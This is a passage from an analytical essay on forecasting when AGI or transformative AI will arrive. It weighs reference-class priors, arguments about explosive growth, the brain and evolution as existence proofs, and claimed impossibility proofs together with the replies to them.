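P(no success in the next m years, after n failed years) = (b + n)/(b + n + m)

If the seventy years from 1956 to the end of 2026 pass without AGI, n is 70. For the next ten years, m is 10. Laplace's assumption makes p equal to 1/2 and b equal to 1, so the chance of ten more years without AGI is 71/81, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 12%.

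| Chance of success in the first year (p) | Years needed for an even chance, as seen in 1956 | Chance per year after 70 failures | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1/170 | 6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 1/370 | 3% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1/1070 | 1% |

Davidson rejects Laplace's starting point because it would have given the scientists at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year chance to 99%. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have started with a much lower probability.

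Once p is low, the failures so far make little difference. If p is 1/300, seventy years of failure reduce the annual chance only to 1/370. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving in the next ten years therefore can't justify that figure by pointing to those failures. In this model, they must have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take about a thousand years, and they need a reason for that belief.

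### Choosing the first number

The result therefore depends mostly on p, which Davidson estimated using four comparisons. He thought the most relevant comparison was with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists eleven such advances, which took a median of 75 years. Because he had picked only successes, he adjusted for the missing failures. His cautious estimate of p was 1/300, which means a 25% chance of success within a century of trying, and his optimistic one was 1/50.

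Davidson also compares AGI with technologies that transformed work and society. He assumes there have been two, and spreads them over history in proportion to how fast technology was advancing at the time. This gives an annual probability of at most 1/130. Mathematical conjectures provide the best data, and about one in 170 unsolved conjectures is resolved each year. But he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

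The remaining comparison checks for absurd results. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same prior ought to work for mind reading, or for medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson had considered this problem. Suppose scientists have spent seventy years working on each of ten such technologies. With p at 1/50, we should expect about 0.8 of them to arrive in the next ten years, which seems like a lot. With p at 1/300, the figure is about 0.26. Davidson concluded that values above 1/100 might give implausible results. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, though he calls all four arguments fairly weak.

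Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model with diagrams. A reader of the LessWrong copy raised a different objection, calling the model useless because AI research has no clear-cut first trial with a sensible probability of success. Certainly nobody could have built AGI in 1957, when many of the steps towards it were still to come.

Davidson tested this by treating AGI as several separate problems, all of which researchers have to solve. The chance of success each year then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly falls. He kept the chance of AGI within the first century of research at 25%, as in the original model with p at 1/300. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% in the original model to 5.4% with two problems and 6.9% with a hundred.

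These figures are so close because the model does not fix the number of remaining problems, and there may be only one. If we knew that three unrelated problems were left, each as old as the field, the chance of AGI by 2036 under Laplace's assumption would fall from 20% to 0.8%. So a sceptic who can name several missing abilities, and show that progress on one would not help with the others, has a much better argument than one who only counts the years without AGI.

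### Counting work instead of years

Counting calendar years gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore also counted research effort, with each trial being a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI.

He set the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as before. Such a field has about four trials a year. Judging by the number of AI papers, AI research was growing by about 11% a year, which gives more than ten trials a year. At that growth rate, the next seven years would contain more research than all the years before them. More trials mean more chances to succeed, but faster growth also means that more trials have already failed. On balance, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%.

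He then treated each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run as a trial. The price of computation had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion since 1956, and he expected it to fall by another factor of 100 by 2036. He also expected spending on the largest run to grow from about $4.6 million in 2020 to between $100 million and $100 billion. Counting trials this way raised the estimate to 15%. Part of the increase came from starting the count later, because if AGI needs at least as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks, we can learn almost nothing from the failures of researchers who had far less.

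In his final estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the weight to each way of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (with a range of 1% to 18%), 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. He made these estimates in 2021. Assuming AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 drops to 4.6%, largely because fewer years remain.

Karnofsky noted that Davidson's figures were not much lower than his own and concluded that he did not have an enormous burden of proof. That is clearly right for 2036, since moving from 8% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. But he needs a ratio of nearly 7 to move from 13% to 50% by 2060, and a ratio of 8 to move from 20% to two in three by 2100. Both are still far smaller than the 176 he needed when he started from a count of centuries. His forecast was also for PASTA, which might arrive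 before AGI.

### Two centuries of steady growth

Economists have a different reason for doubt. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for more than two hundred years. PASTA might make it double every year or faster, instead of every two or three decades. If that were about to happen, we might expect growth to be speeding up already, but it was slowing in the richest countries when Karnofsky wrote. He found this objection reasonable, and it made him especially doubtful of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

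He answers that two hundred years is a short part of economic history. Over thousands of years, growth has mostly accelerated. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* fits a curve to that longer record, and the curve reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The reasoning is that a larger economy can support more people and more invention, which make it grow faster still. In another report, on whether AI could push economic growth above 30% a year by 2100, Davidson concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible.

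Curves of this kind have failed before. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that fitted one to the world's population and projected an infinite population by 2026. The earlier growth was real, but it has since slowed, and the population is now about eight billion.

The slowdown in population growth also weakens Roodman's projection, as Karnofsky acknowledges. As people became richer they had fewer children, so economic growth no longer led to more inventors, who had in turn produced more growth. Karnofsky suggests that technology could restore this feedback, but machines would have to do the work of the additional inventors. The projection therefore depends on such machines, so the long record of growth can't be independent evidence that they are coming. The record does show that growth has not always been steady, which makes the last two centuries weaker evidence against transformative AI than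 they first appear.

Karnofsky also considers the complaint that AI researchers have always said success was near. He relies on a review by Muehlhauser, which found one main period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

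Failed forecasts of AGI are a good reason to give less weight to later forecasts from the same kind of person, but they add little evidence about how hard AGI is to build. Davidson's formula already counts the absence of AGI in the 1970s among its seventy failures. A sceptic who lowers the probability because AGI wasn't built, and lowers it again because people had expected it to be, is counting much of the same evidence twice.

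### Must explosive growth meet a higher standard?

Thorstad applies the saying about extraordinary claims to the singularity hypothesis, which is narrower than the claim that transformative AI is coming. The hypothesis holds that AI will learn to improve itself, and that its intelligence will then grow faster and faster until it is far beyond ours. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI becomes a thousand times more intelligent within 17.9 months and infinitely intelligent at 18. Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but objects to the claim that this accelerating growth would follow.

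Thorstad argues that sustained growth at such rates is so unusual that its advocates must offer "many excellent reasons" to expect it. Until they do, he thinks we should give the hypothesis low credence. In the working paper, Thorstad (2022), he had written "very low".

Thorstad gives four further reasons for doubt:

- Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the research needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold.
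- One slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.
- Resources and the laws of physics set limits. The best chips already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- More computing power has brought much smaller gains in performance. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computation produced roughly linear improvements.

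Thorstad finds the main opposing arguments too weak to overcome these doubts. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a small increase in a designer's ability can produce a much larger improvement in what they design, and gave the example of Alan Turing and the computer. Thorstad replies that a single case from the start of a field, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the pattern will last. Bostrom's model assumes that AI's capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the effort behind better chips had risen enormously.

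These are good objections to the arguments Thorstad examines. But he lists the need for extraordinary evidence as a fifth reason for doubt, and it is not clear that it adds anything to the other four. If explosive growth has a low prior because ideas run out, bottlenecks appear and resources are limited, then those same facts make the claim extraordinary. Someone who lowers the probability for each of them, and then again because the claim is extraordinary, counts them twice. Thorstad could answer that the low prior comes from how rarely anything grows this way, and the other reasons from what we know about computing, but then he has to keep the two kinds of evidence separate.

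Diminishing returns also do not rule out accelerating growth. Davidson's report uses a standard economic model of research, in which A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

When φ is below zero, each advance makes the next one harder. Suppose that AI systems do the research, and that better technology increases the amount they can do in proportion to A^k. Then dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ+k). The percentage growth rate falls if φ + k is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. With φ at −1, for example, the rate falls if k is 1.5 and rises if k is 3. Thorstad himself notes that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. To settle the matter, someone has to estimate φ and k and show how long they would stay at those values, and Thorstad is right that the second part is hard.

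Transformative AI requires much less than this. If the same bottleneck applied to all research and limited AI to making it ten times faster, there would be no singularity. But the pace of technological progress would still increase by far more than the doubling that Ord uses as a milestone for civilisation-scale change. Thorstad's argument is a reason to doubt forecasts of machines vastly more intelligent than people, but it leaves the date of transformative AI largely open.

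### Which comparison is the right one?

A sixty-year-old smoker who runs marathons can be grouped with smokers, runners or other sixty-year-olds, and each group has a different death rate. Statisticians call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem. It also affects estimates of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, for which there is far less data. The table applies several of the comparisons to the ten years from 2027 to 2036. The first two rows are simple frequencies, and the others use the formula, counting from 1956 unless the row gives another date.

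| Comparison | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|
| The most important century, at 1 in 1,000 per century | 0.01% |
| Changes like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, two in about 10,000 years | 0.2% |
| Attempts to automate work since 5000 BC, with p = 1/100 | 0.1% |
| Ambitious technologies, cautious estimate | 3% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 4% |
| Two transformative technologies, adjusted for the pace of progress | at most 5% |
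| Ambitious technologies, optimistic estimate | 8% |
| Laplace's rule | 12% |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest, even before any details of how AI works are considered. Epoch AI also finds that Davidson's conclusions depend heavily on the choice of reference classes. A person can therefore make transformative AI look either extraordinary or fairly ordinary by choosing what to compare it with.

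Another comment on the *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests counting the people who take an interest in when AI will arrive, instead of counting years. If their number grows exponentially until AGI appears, about half of all such people will live within one doubling time of its arrival. If the group doubles every five years, someone who considers himself a random member should therefore give AGI an even chance of arriving within about five years, even if he knows nothing about AI. But an enthusiast in the 1960s could have reasoned the same way, and so could anyone since, as long as the group kept growing.

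Some choices are clearly worse than others. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally treats the Bronze Age as if it had produced new technology at the modern rate. When Davidson weighted the years before 1956 by population, economic growth or technological progress, those seven thousand years counted as about 140 to 220 modern ones. If they count as 168, the 0.1% in the table becomes about 3%. Laplace's rule fails too, because it gives an absurd prediction for the 1950s.

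The absence of AGI so far also provides evidence about p. Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to a p of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020 the weight on 1/10 would have fallen from a third to 7%, because that value made an earlier success very likely. The weights on the other two would have been 36% and 56%. The absence of AGI is therefore strong evidence against the most optimistic value, but it hardly distinguishes between expecting AGI to take a century and expecting it to take a millennium.

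A better test would use other technologies. Davidson suggests checking how well his method would have predicted the inventions that people in 1920 expected to be important, but he had not done this. Until someone does, no reference class has been shown to deserve special status. The classes with the best data tend to be the least like AGI, and those most like AGI contain only a few hand-picked cases. Using several classes and giving most weight to the closest, as Davidson did, is more sensible than relying on one, but the weights still depend on judgment.

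The comparisons that survive these objections mostly give AGI a 1% to 10% chance of arriving in the next ten years. To move from 3% to 30%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 14 times more probable if AGI is coming in that time than if it is not. A sceptic who moves from 3% to 0.1% needs evidence that is about 31 times more probable if AGI is not coming in that time than if it is.

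## What does the human brain prove about what engineers can build?

People who expect AGI often start from the fact that general intelligence already exists. Human beings have it, and the human brain is a physical object weighing about 1.4 kilograms. This is an existence proof, an argument that something can be done because an example of it already exists. It is hard to dispute, but people use it to support claims that go much further than the example does. Here are five claims, from the weakest to the strongest:

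1. General intelligence is physically possible.
2. A machine could have it.
3. People can build such a machine.
4. People can build one soon.
5. People can build one soon with present methods.

Each of these claims implies all the claims above it, so none can be more probable than the one before. The brain proves only that general intelligence is physically possible. To conclude that a machine could have it, we also have to assume that living tissue is not essential. To conclude that people can build the machine, we have to assume that they can find a working design with the time, data and money they have. The claim that they will build it soon requires evidence about the pace of progress, and the claim that they can do so with present methods requires evidence about what those methods can do.

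Suppose an optimist is 95% sure that a machine could have general intelligence, 90% sure that people can build one if so, and 30% sure that they will do it within ten years if they can. Multiplying these gives about a 26% chance of AGI within ten years. If she also thinks that present methods would be enough in 60% of those cases, the chance of AGI within ten years using present methods is about 15%. A sceptic could accept everything the brain proves, as she does, and disagree with her only about the pace of progress. Replacing her 30% with 3% would lower the chance of AGI within ten years to less than 3%.

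As an existence proof, the human brain is a good answer to the claim that AGI can never exist, but it hardly counts against the view that AGI is a long way off. Davidson, for example, gave 10% of the weight in his forecast to the possibility that AGI is impossible. If the brain ruled out that possibility completely, and he shared its weight among the others in proportion, his 8% chance of AGI by 2036 would rise to about 9%.

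### Birds and aeroplanes

Birds were an existence proof for flight, but they gave no evidence of how close people were to building a flying machine. The proof was just as good in 1500, when Leonardo da Vinci was designing flying machines, as in 1900, three years before the Wright brothers flew.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts Ord uses as an example, suggested in a 2021 essay what that evidence might have been. The essay compares two imaginary debates. In one, a sceptic called Longs argues that brains seem to learn by a different process from artificial neural networks, that their chemistry may matter as well as their wiring, and that they grow new cells. In the other, set before the invention of the aeroplane, Longs argues that birds flap their wings, that the movement of air between their feathers may matter, and that machines can't grow new feathers. Aeroplanes later flew without copying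 any of these features.

Longs's opponent, Shorty, thinks progress depends mainly on a few key variables. For flight, the key variable is an engine's power relative to its weight. Once engines match bird muscle, Shorty expects the remaining details to take no more than a few years. For AI, Shorty's key variables are the size of the network and the length of its training, so the milestone is enough computing power to train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. When Kokotajlo wrote, the biggest network was about a thousandth of the brain's size.

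Kokotajlo had guessed that power-to-weight was the key variable before he had any data. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its power-to-weight was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. Power-to-weight had improved over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched birds. A friend had told Kokotajlo that the Wright brothers succeeded because they studied birds and experimented quickly, for instance in wind tunnels. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but that the decade of its invention depended on engines.

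The match is striking, but it is only one case, and Kokotajlo already knew when the Wright brothers had flown. He calls the match weak evidence for Shorty's view of AI and would like someone to study other attempts to design something that already had an obvious counterpart in nature. He thinks it would be strong evidence for short timelines if flight turned out to be typical.

The milestone for AI is also harder to locate. Engineers can measure the power of an engine and a bird's muscle in the same units, but nobody knows how many computer operations per second would match a brain, and estimates differ by factors of thousands. So two people could accept Shorty's argument and still disagree about whether AI passed the milestone years ago.

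Kokotajlo also argues that more power makes it easier to find a design that works. People with engines a hundred times stronger can get off the ground with crude designs that would be hopeless with weaker ones, though even such an engine would not have made Leonardo's machine fly. His example of a crude design was a U-shaped craft with a helicopter rotor on each tip and its weight slung low, which he thought would keep it stable.

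A reader pointed out that the craft would not right itself as a hanging lamp does. A lamp swings back to the middle because the ceiling holds its hook still, but a rotor tilts with the craft, so it pushes the craft sideways and does nothing to right it. Kokotajlo admitted the mistake and wrote in a later review that the example had contradicted his point, which he still thinks is sound. But the mistake is awkward for him because steering and stability were among the problems that Longs had raised. A stronger engine doesn't keep an aircraft level, so somebody had to solve that problem as well.

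### Stars and power stations

Another reader asked whether a different example would support the opposite conclusion, and rewrote the debate to be about nuclear fusion. Longs says that stars are the only places where we know fusion can sustain itself, and that doing it in anything smaller than the sun will be difficult. Shorty replies that the key variables are temperature and pressure, so a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot gas in place with magnets, should be enough. Shorty adds that if the gas escapes, we just need better magnets. When the reader wrote this, physicists had been building tokamaks for about sixty years, and nobody had built a fusion power station.

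Stars prove that fusion can release energy for billions of years, but that left open most of what engineers needed to know. The sun holds its fuel together with the gravity of its enormous mass, which engineers can't reproduce. Even the sun's core gives off less heat per unit of volume than a human body, so a power station needs a much more intense reaction than the sun's.

| Goal | Example in nature | What engineers have to replace | Result so far |
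|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Birds | Muscles and flapping wings | Powered flight in 1903 |
| Fusion power | Stars | Gravity | Experiments, but no commercial power station |
| AGI | People | Nobody is sure | In dispute |

The brain is a more encouraging example than the sun because it is small, works at body temperature, and already does the kind of work that engineers want from a machine. But birds and stars were more helpful in another way, because people could list what a machine would need to do. By 1900 engineers could say that a flying machine had to produce enough lift and thrust and stay under control. Physicists can say how hot and dense the fuel in a fusion reactor must be, and for how long. Researchers have no similar list for general intelligence, so they can't measure how much work remains.

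Fusion also shows that Shorty can be right about the key variables and still be wrong about the "few years", because controlling the gas may be most of the work. Anyone who applies his argument to AI has to show that the remaining details are more like steering an aeroplane than like controlling a hot gas, and the example of the brain can't show that.

### What makes a missing ability a good objection?

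Kokotajlo mainly criticized a common argument for long timelines. Its proponents point to something that brains can do and AI cannot, add that evolution took a very long time to produce it, and conclude that engineers will need a long time too. He thinks the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build.

His reason is that brains would be complicated and efficient whether or not transformative AI has to be. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a brain would be enough for transformative AI. Evolution would still have produced a complicated brain, because it modifies whatever is already there and doesn't favour designs that people can understand. It would also have produced an efficient one, because animals that waste energy need more food.

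Suppose a complicated brain has a 99% probability if transformative AI is hard to build and a 95% probability if it is easy. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.04, so someone who started at 50% for "hard" should move to 51%.

This reasoning applies to features of the brain, but not to the record of people trying to reproduce them. Decades of failed attempts are still some evidence that an ability is hard to engineer.

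According to Kokotajlo, a sceptic who points to a property of the brain that AI lacks has to show that transformative AI probably needs that property, and that researchers are unlikely to work it out fairly quickly once networks have passed the milestone for size and training.

Kokotajlo applies this to data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. A weak version of the argument is that people learn from far less data than neural networks do, nobody knows why, and so AI must be decades away. This leaves out whether AI could make up for the difference with more data, as aeroplanes made up for their inefficiency with more fuel. A better version would explain why more data can't teach certain necessary skills, and why no more efficient method is likely to turn up soon. Kokotajlo thinks this could be a good argument, though he doubts some of its premises. He suspects that in 1895 someone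 could have argued just as plausibly that a flying machine needed a bird's energy efficiency, or that control in the air would take far longer to master. Both arguments would have been wrong, because aeroplanes could fly without that efficiency and control was less difficult than the訴argument assumed.

A reader replied that EfficientZero, a system for playing video games, had quickly disproved the claim that data-efficient AI was decades away. EfficientZero learned to play simple Atari games from about two hours of experience. That is a good counterexample to the idea that neural networks could never learn quickly, but learning a game with a clear score is much easier than learning a profession.

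The two conditions are a fair test of an objection that rests on one missing property, but they are less fair to a sceptic who has a long list. Suppose ten properties are missing, and each has a 10% chance of being both necessary and slow to find. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one property causes a long delay is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The sceptic could not show that any particular property meets both conditions, but she would still be right to expect a delay. She does need a reason for the 10%, because at 1% the probability of a long delay would be below 10%.

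### A proof that machines cannot learn to be human-like

Lycan's rule is that people who call something impossible must argue for it, and some researchers have tried to do so for AGI. The most ambitious attempt is a mathematical proof by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could do it in principle. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle, and they try to prove that people cannot build human-like AI in practice by training it on data.

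"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. She can draw examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no mistakes. She can use any machine learning method, including ones not yet invented, at no cost.

Each situation is a string of n zeros and ones, so a larger n allows more complicated situations. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, for which:

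P(A(s) ∈ B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability that a blind guess would do so, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat guessing. The margin can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If ten of a thousand possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With n at 100 and a margin of 1/n², a program that succeeds 1.01% of the time is good enough. Her method may even fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success does not shrink too fast either.

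A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of n, the size of the input. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, far too many for any computer.

The proof relies on a different problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Someone receives pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n zeros and ones and y is a single zero or one. He knows that either a small, fast program can predict y from x perfectly, or no small program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin, and he has to find out which is true. The two cases are very different, but there is no fast way to tell them apart, because a perfect program could be any one of an enormous number of candidates.

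Van Rooij and her colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method that achieves her goal.
2. Take any case of Hirahara's problem and give her the pairs as data, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Her method produces a program. Test it on new pairs, repeat the whole process many times, and keep the program with the best score.
4. If a perfect program exists, her best program will almost certainly do noticeably better than a coin. If no small program can beat a coin, hers can't either.
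5. The score therefore gives a fast answer to Hirahara's problem. No fast answer exists, so neither does Dr Ingenia's method.

The claim that no fast answer exists assumes that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution. Most computer scientists believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it. Few critics would object to the proof for relying on it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like but fails in a vast number of situations. They deliberately gave Dr Ingenia easier conditions than real engineers have, since real engineers work with messy data and limited budgets. They reply to people impressed by current systems that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

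### Does the proof apply to people?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in the step where Dr Ingenia receives the pairs from Hirahara's problem. Those pairs need not have anything to do with human behaviour, so her method could work well on people and fail on the pairs without contradiction. The proof works only if her method has to learn from every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. It therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s, but a fast method may still be able to learn human behaviour.

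Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels, every step of the proof stays the same, so learning the labels should be intractable. But in 2012 a neural network learned to classify these images. The same argument would even imply that no computer can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

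Computers can learn these tasks because the data have structure. Nearby points in a photograph tend to belong to the same object, and the network that succeeded in 2012 had a design suited to such patterns. Human behaviour has structure too. People's chess moves follow the rules, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. To show that human behaviour is intractable to learn, someone would have to describe its structure mathematically and prove that no learning method can exploit it.

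Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish narrow tasks from people's ability to deal with an unlimited range of situations. They could answer that classifying photographs is a narrow task, but no step of their proof depends on this distinction. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has also stressed that the distribution isn't wholly arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample it efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows data that no person would produce, such as strings with no recognisable grammar.

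A more promising repair would start from the fact that people with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure, including some that nobody could work out from the results alone. Guerzhoy gives the example of a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key. Without the key, no machine or other person could learn to predict the encrypted text, so failing at this would not make a machine less intelligent than a human.

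The journal that published the theorem has since published Guerzhoy's reply. Van Rooij and Guest still rely on the theorem in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which warns psychologists against treating AI systems as minds. In Radboud University's announcement of that paper, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij cites their earlier research to support the claim that training can never bring AI to human-level cognition, and adds that companies won't get close even with "astronomical levels of resources". The announcement doesn't answer Guerzhoy, and without an answer, the theorem gives no reason to lower the probability that people can build AGI.

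Two further gaps would remain even if someone repaired the proof. Intractability describes how difficulty grows as situations get more complicated. It doesn't identify when a task becomes too hard, so it can't show that any particular system will fail. The theorem is also about imitating people, and transformative AI doesn't have to imitate anyone. A program could change the world by designing better drugs than any chemist, even if it made choices no chemist would make.

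Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses the existence proof against claims that producing beings with human-level language is intractable. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced such beings. If producing them is intractable, then either the standard assumption about hard problems is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

This would be a stronger use of the example than merely pointing at a brain. Cognitive scientists already tend to assume that a mind can run on limited resources. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls this the "Tractable Cognition thesis", which holds that people's mental abilities must work in a realistic time with the resources they have. But a program that runs quickly can still be very hard to find, as van Rooij and her colleagues allow. Guerzhoy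 points out that evolution did find one, but evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour, and it had a whole planet and billions of years to work with. Its success shows that the search can succeed, but not that engineers have the resources to repeat it. How lucky evolution had to be is a separate question.

### Must a machine copy the brain?

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible for a different reason. As Rapaport (2023) reconstructs their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they claim that engineers could build human-level intelligence only by emulating the brain in software, which would require a mathematical model that reliably predicts the brain's behaviour. They say no such model can exist because the brain is a complex system, by which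 they mean a system that no mathematical model can reliably predict.

Landgrebe and Smith disagree with van Rooij's group about where the difficulty lies. Van Rooij and her colleagues argue that Dr Ingenia would fail even with a perfect source of data. Landgrebe and Smith say that no distribution exists from which engineers could draw suitable training data for language, because what people say depends too much on the speakers and their circumstances.

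Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, doubts that AGI requires an emulation. He uses "emulate" to mean reproducing a system's behaviour by the same internal steps, and "simulate" to mean getting the same results by any method that works. For example, two programs can sort a list of names using different procedures. Most AI researchers would accept a simulation, and it need not be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith demand the reliability of a mathematical proof from self-driving cars, but human drivers don't have it. Rapaport thinks it matters more whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

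He also objects that they rule out only the kinds of mathematics now in use. They write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", but their conclusion requires this to be true of every possible type. The experts they cite on complex systems take the opposite view, that such systems are algorithmic and that science can understand them.

These objections closely match Kokotajlo's two conditions. Landgrebe and Smith have not shown either that AGI needs a perfect model of the brain or that better models will never come. Their argument identifies a real difficulty for anyone who plans to build AGI by copying a brain in detail. Engineers with another plan can largely ignore it, just as the Wright brothers could build an airplane without copying feathers.

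### Objections to present methods

Someone can reject every proof that AGI is impossible and still doubt that companies' current methods will produce it. Most of these doubts are about language models, which produce text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Landgrebe and Smith write in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* that such systems "merely compute the most likely symbol output sequence". This describes the form of the output but doesn't show which abilities a system might need to predict well, just as saying that a chess player merely chooses the next move doesn't show how strong the player is.

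Guerzhoy sorts the arguments of well-known sceptics according to what they say is impossible, and his categories bear on different claims in the list that began with the brain:

| Kind of objection | Example | Claim it challenges |
|---|---|---|
| No ordinary computer can do it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof | A machine could have general intelligence |
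| A computer could do it, but might take far too long | Jerry Fodor's argument that people somehow pick out which facts matter, a problem that is intractable in general | People can build such a machine |
| Language models can't represent the necessary process | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" | Present methods are enough |
| Language models can't learn the process from a feasible amount of data | Yann LeCun's argument that they lack an internal model of the world | Present methods are enough |

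Even Penrose's argument does not rule out thinking machines. He allows that human thought may be a computational process of some kind, but one that an ordinary computer cannot carry out. If he is right, engineers would need a new kind of machine, and the brain would still prove that such a machine can exist.

The "stochastic parrots" comparison likens language models to much simpler programs that predict each word from a fixed number of previous words. Such a program can't add numbers of arbitrary length, because some of the digits it needs will fall outside that fixed number of words. Guerzhoy thinks that intuitions based on these programs become less accurate as language models grow and train for longer. Mathematical results also suggest that a big enough neural network can represent a very wide range of processes, including a model of the world. Many objections that seem to be about what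 language models can represent are therefore about what they can learn from the available data.

That doubt is reasonable, but neither a theorem nor a brain can settle it at present. A child learns to talk from far less text than a language model uses, which proves that some learner can do so, but not that a language model can. The useful evidence comes from training such systems and seeing which abilities they gain and which they still lack. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone proves it is possible.

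## Does evolution show that intelligence is easy to produce?

Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer. Several writers have concluded that engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do the same fairly soon. If these writers are right, human evolution is evidence about how hard AGI is to build, as well as proof that general intelligence is possible.

The roboticist Hans Moravec has argued this way since the 1970s. He pointed out that evolution had produced several intelligent species under limits that engineers don't share. He also thought that engineering was already far ahead of evolution in some areas and would catch up in the others. These examples, he wrote, should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". David Chalmers put the argument into two premises:

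1. Evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary physical means, without a miracle.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Scientists generally accept the first premise. The second contains almost the whole conclusion, including the words "before long", so anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split the argument into smaller steps. They call one version the argument from problem difficulty:

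1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not very hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, starts with the same two premises but doesn't rely on engineers being clever. Its third premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the search that natural selection carried out in our past. Programs would compete, the best would be copied with changes, and human-level intelligence would eventually appear even if nobody understood how it worked.

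Premise 3 of the argument from problem difficulty assumes that engineers are at least nearly as good as evolution at this kind of problem. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that were easier for people than for evolution. But bacteria have been copying themselves from raw materials for billions of years, and no engineer has built a machine that can. Shulman and Bostrom accept that confidence in engineers has to come from outside the argument. Someone with enough of that confidence wouldn't need the argument, because she would expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution.

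### Why our own existence is weak evidence

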